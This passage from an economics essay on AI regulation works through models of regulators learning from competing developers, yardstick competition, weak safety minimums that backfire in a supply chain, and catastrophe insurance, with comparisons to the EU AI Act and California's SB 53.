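Most of the models so far have one developer, whereas real regulators deal with several. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition can leave the regulator with less information, even though the regulator can ask one company about another.

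In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that would replace an existing product. One firm, the incumbent, sells the existing product. The incumbent and its rivals would each offer a version of the new technology, and the best version would take the whole market. All the firms know how good each version would be, but the regulator doesn't. The firms can only make recommendations, without proof, and the regulator can't pay them or commit to a policy in advance.

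A rival earns nothing now, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, even if its product is worse than the existing one. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from the rival's advice. The incumbent recommends approval only if it would win with a product that earns more than its present one. The regulator can trust that recommendation, but the incumbent will oppose a better technology if a rival would win.

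Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, independently of the others. With *n* firms, the chance that the best version is an improvement is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The incumbent has a one-in-*n* chance of offering the best version. If the regulator is so worried about harm that it approves nothing without trustworthy good news, it approves the technology with probability

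$$\frac{1 - 0.5^n}{n}$$

| Firms | Chance that the best version is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

A regulator that approves by default can make the opposite mistake and let a harmful technology through. It learns that the technology is bad only when no rival recommends it and the incumbent opposes it. With five firms, there is a 3% chance that every version is worse than the existing product. In four out of five of these cases, a rival would win the market and recommend approval, and the regulator would approve.

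Callander and Li suggest giving the incumbent a temporary monopoly on the new technology to make it more candid. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a year now and would earn 15 a year from the new technology until rivals displaced it. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, it would need 11 years of protection before it recommended approval. If the new technology would earn it 30 a year, four years would be enough. The regulator gets better information but delays competition, and it has to set the length of protection without knowing how much the incumbent would earn.

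Regulators can also use competition to obtain information, as in Andrei Shleifer's 1985 theory of yardstick competition. Shleifer's regulator sees each firm's costs and pays each firm based on the costs of similar firms. Suppose three developers run the same safety test, at costs of 2, 2 and 5. The regulator pays each the average cost of the other two, which is 3.5 for each of the first two and 2 for the third. The third loses 3, so it has a strong reason to cut its cost. If it cuts its cost to 2, all three are paid 2 and break even.

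A developer's own cost doesn't affect its payment, so it keeps whatever it saves and gains nothing by appearing inefficient. This removes the ratchet effect, as long as the developers don't agree to keep their costs high. The scheme also requires the developers to be alike. If the third developer's test costs 5 because its model is more dangerous and needs more work, paying it only 2 would penalize it for necessary testing.

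Shleifer's regulator benefits from competition because it can verify costs, make payments and infer one firm's cost from another's. Callander and Li's regulator can do none of these things, and it can't infer one firm's quality from another's either. Callander and Li note that their findings don't apply when firms can provide hard evidence, such as reliable test results.

Callander and Li also set aside an outcome in which the regulator learns everything. With three or more firms, the regulator could ignore any firm that contradicted the others, so no firm could mislead it alone. But this would require firms with nothing to gain to take part, and Callander and Li think those firms would stay silent. The European Commission could change that, because it can demand information from them and fine them for misleading answers.

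The AI Act also contains a partial yardstick. According to Buscemi and colleagues, many of its obligations depend on the evolving state of the art, so if one developer demonstrates an inexpensive safeguard, authorities could expect its rivals to use something similar. But if only a few companies build the most capable models, they may all prefer that none of them demonstrates a safeguard that would raise costs for the whole group.

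### When a weak rule lowers safety

A regulator must also decide which company in a supply chain to regulate. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (July 2026) reported on research from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is an earlier version of that research.

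In the simplest version of their model, a developer first builds a general-purpose model with safety level *s*₀. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts it and raises the safety level to *s*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If each receives half, and the revenue and cost terms are all set to 1, their profits are

$$\text{developer: } \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - s_0^2, \qquad \text{specialist: } \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

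Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds, final safety falls to 0.49. The developer can then stop contributing to safety, because it knows that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist still earns a small profit by doing so, and the developer earns more than before.

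| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A minimum above 0.5 improves safety if both companies stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak minimum for the specialist makes the product less safe whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

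Strong requirements for both companies can make both better off. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue it brings, so both do too little without regulation. They would gain from an agreement to do more, but each would be tempted to break it. Regulation can enforce the agreement.

These results assume that the companies know each other's costs, that the specialist always meets the minimum, and that safety work by one company can replace work by the other. The last assumption is reasonable for a chatbot's tone or its accuracy on medical questions. It is less plausible for a model that can help with cyberattacks, because a specialist may be unable to remove that ability and criminals may use the model without going through the specialist. The results come from theory and simulations, not from observing companies under real laws.

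Neither EU nor California law closely matches the case in which regulation backfires. California's SB 53 applies to the developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and specialised systems, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed many obligations for high-risk systems, so for now relatively more of the requirements fall on the developers of general-purpose models. In the model, a modest requirement for the general-purpose developer alone raises safety, but by less than strong requirements for both that developer and the maker of the specialised system.

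### Rewards for revealing information

Both laws leave out most of the payments that economists use to get information from developers.

| Instrument in the models | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for safety effort | None | None |
| Fee that a developer can lose if its test results are poor | None | None |
| Bonus for finding a hazard | None | None |
| Cap on users, then approval or withdrawal | Only in a sandbox, if the agreed plan includes one | None |
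| Order to withdraw a model | Yes, backed by fines | None |
| Penalty for misleading the regulator | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

The AI Act comes closest to rewarding openness in its rules on fines, which require the Commission to take into account any commitments a developer has made, including those in voluntary codes of practice. But a smaller fine benefits only a developer that expects to be fined. A developer that finds a hazard in its own model before release, fixes it and reports it receives no reward from the regulator.

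This gap matters most when the harm could exceed the developer's assets, because liability then gives the developer too little reason to search for hazards. Neither law requires developers to carry insurance for such harm. Requiring it could increase the money available to victims and reward developers for revealing good safety practices.

In the safeguard example, an insurer that covered the full €5 billion would expect to pay out €200 million on average without the safeguard and €50 million with it. If the insurer could verify the safeguard and set its premium accordingly, the developer would save €150 million in premiums by spending €50 million on the safeguard. The lower premium would be a kind of payment for evidence, which the public regulator can't offer.

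The developer might not buy this insurance voluntarily. If it had assets of €1 billion and no insurance, it could lose at most €1 billion in an accident, and its average loss without the safeguard would be €40 million. That is less than a premium of €200 million or €50 million, so it would rather go uninsured. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, therefore argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers should be required to insure, but only against catastrophic risks. Trout would exclude insurers that the developer owns, since these leave the risk with the developer.

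Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Whether insurance improves safety depends on how well the insurer monitors the developer and prices the risk. Insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check that the others were careful, although they could also agree to be lenient with one another.
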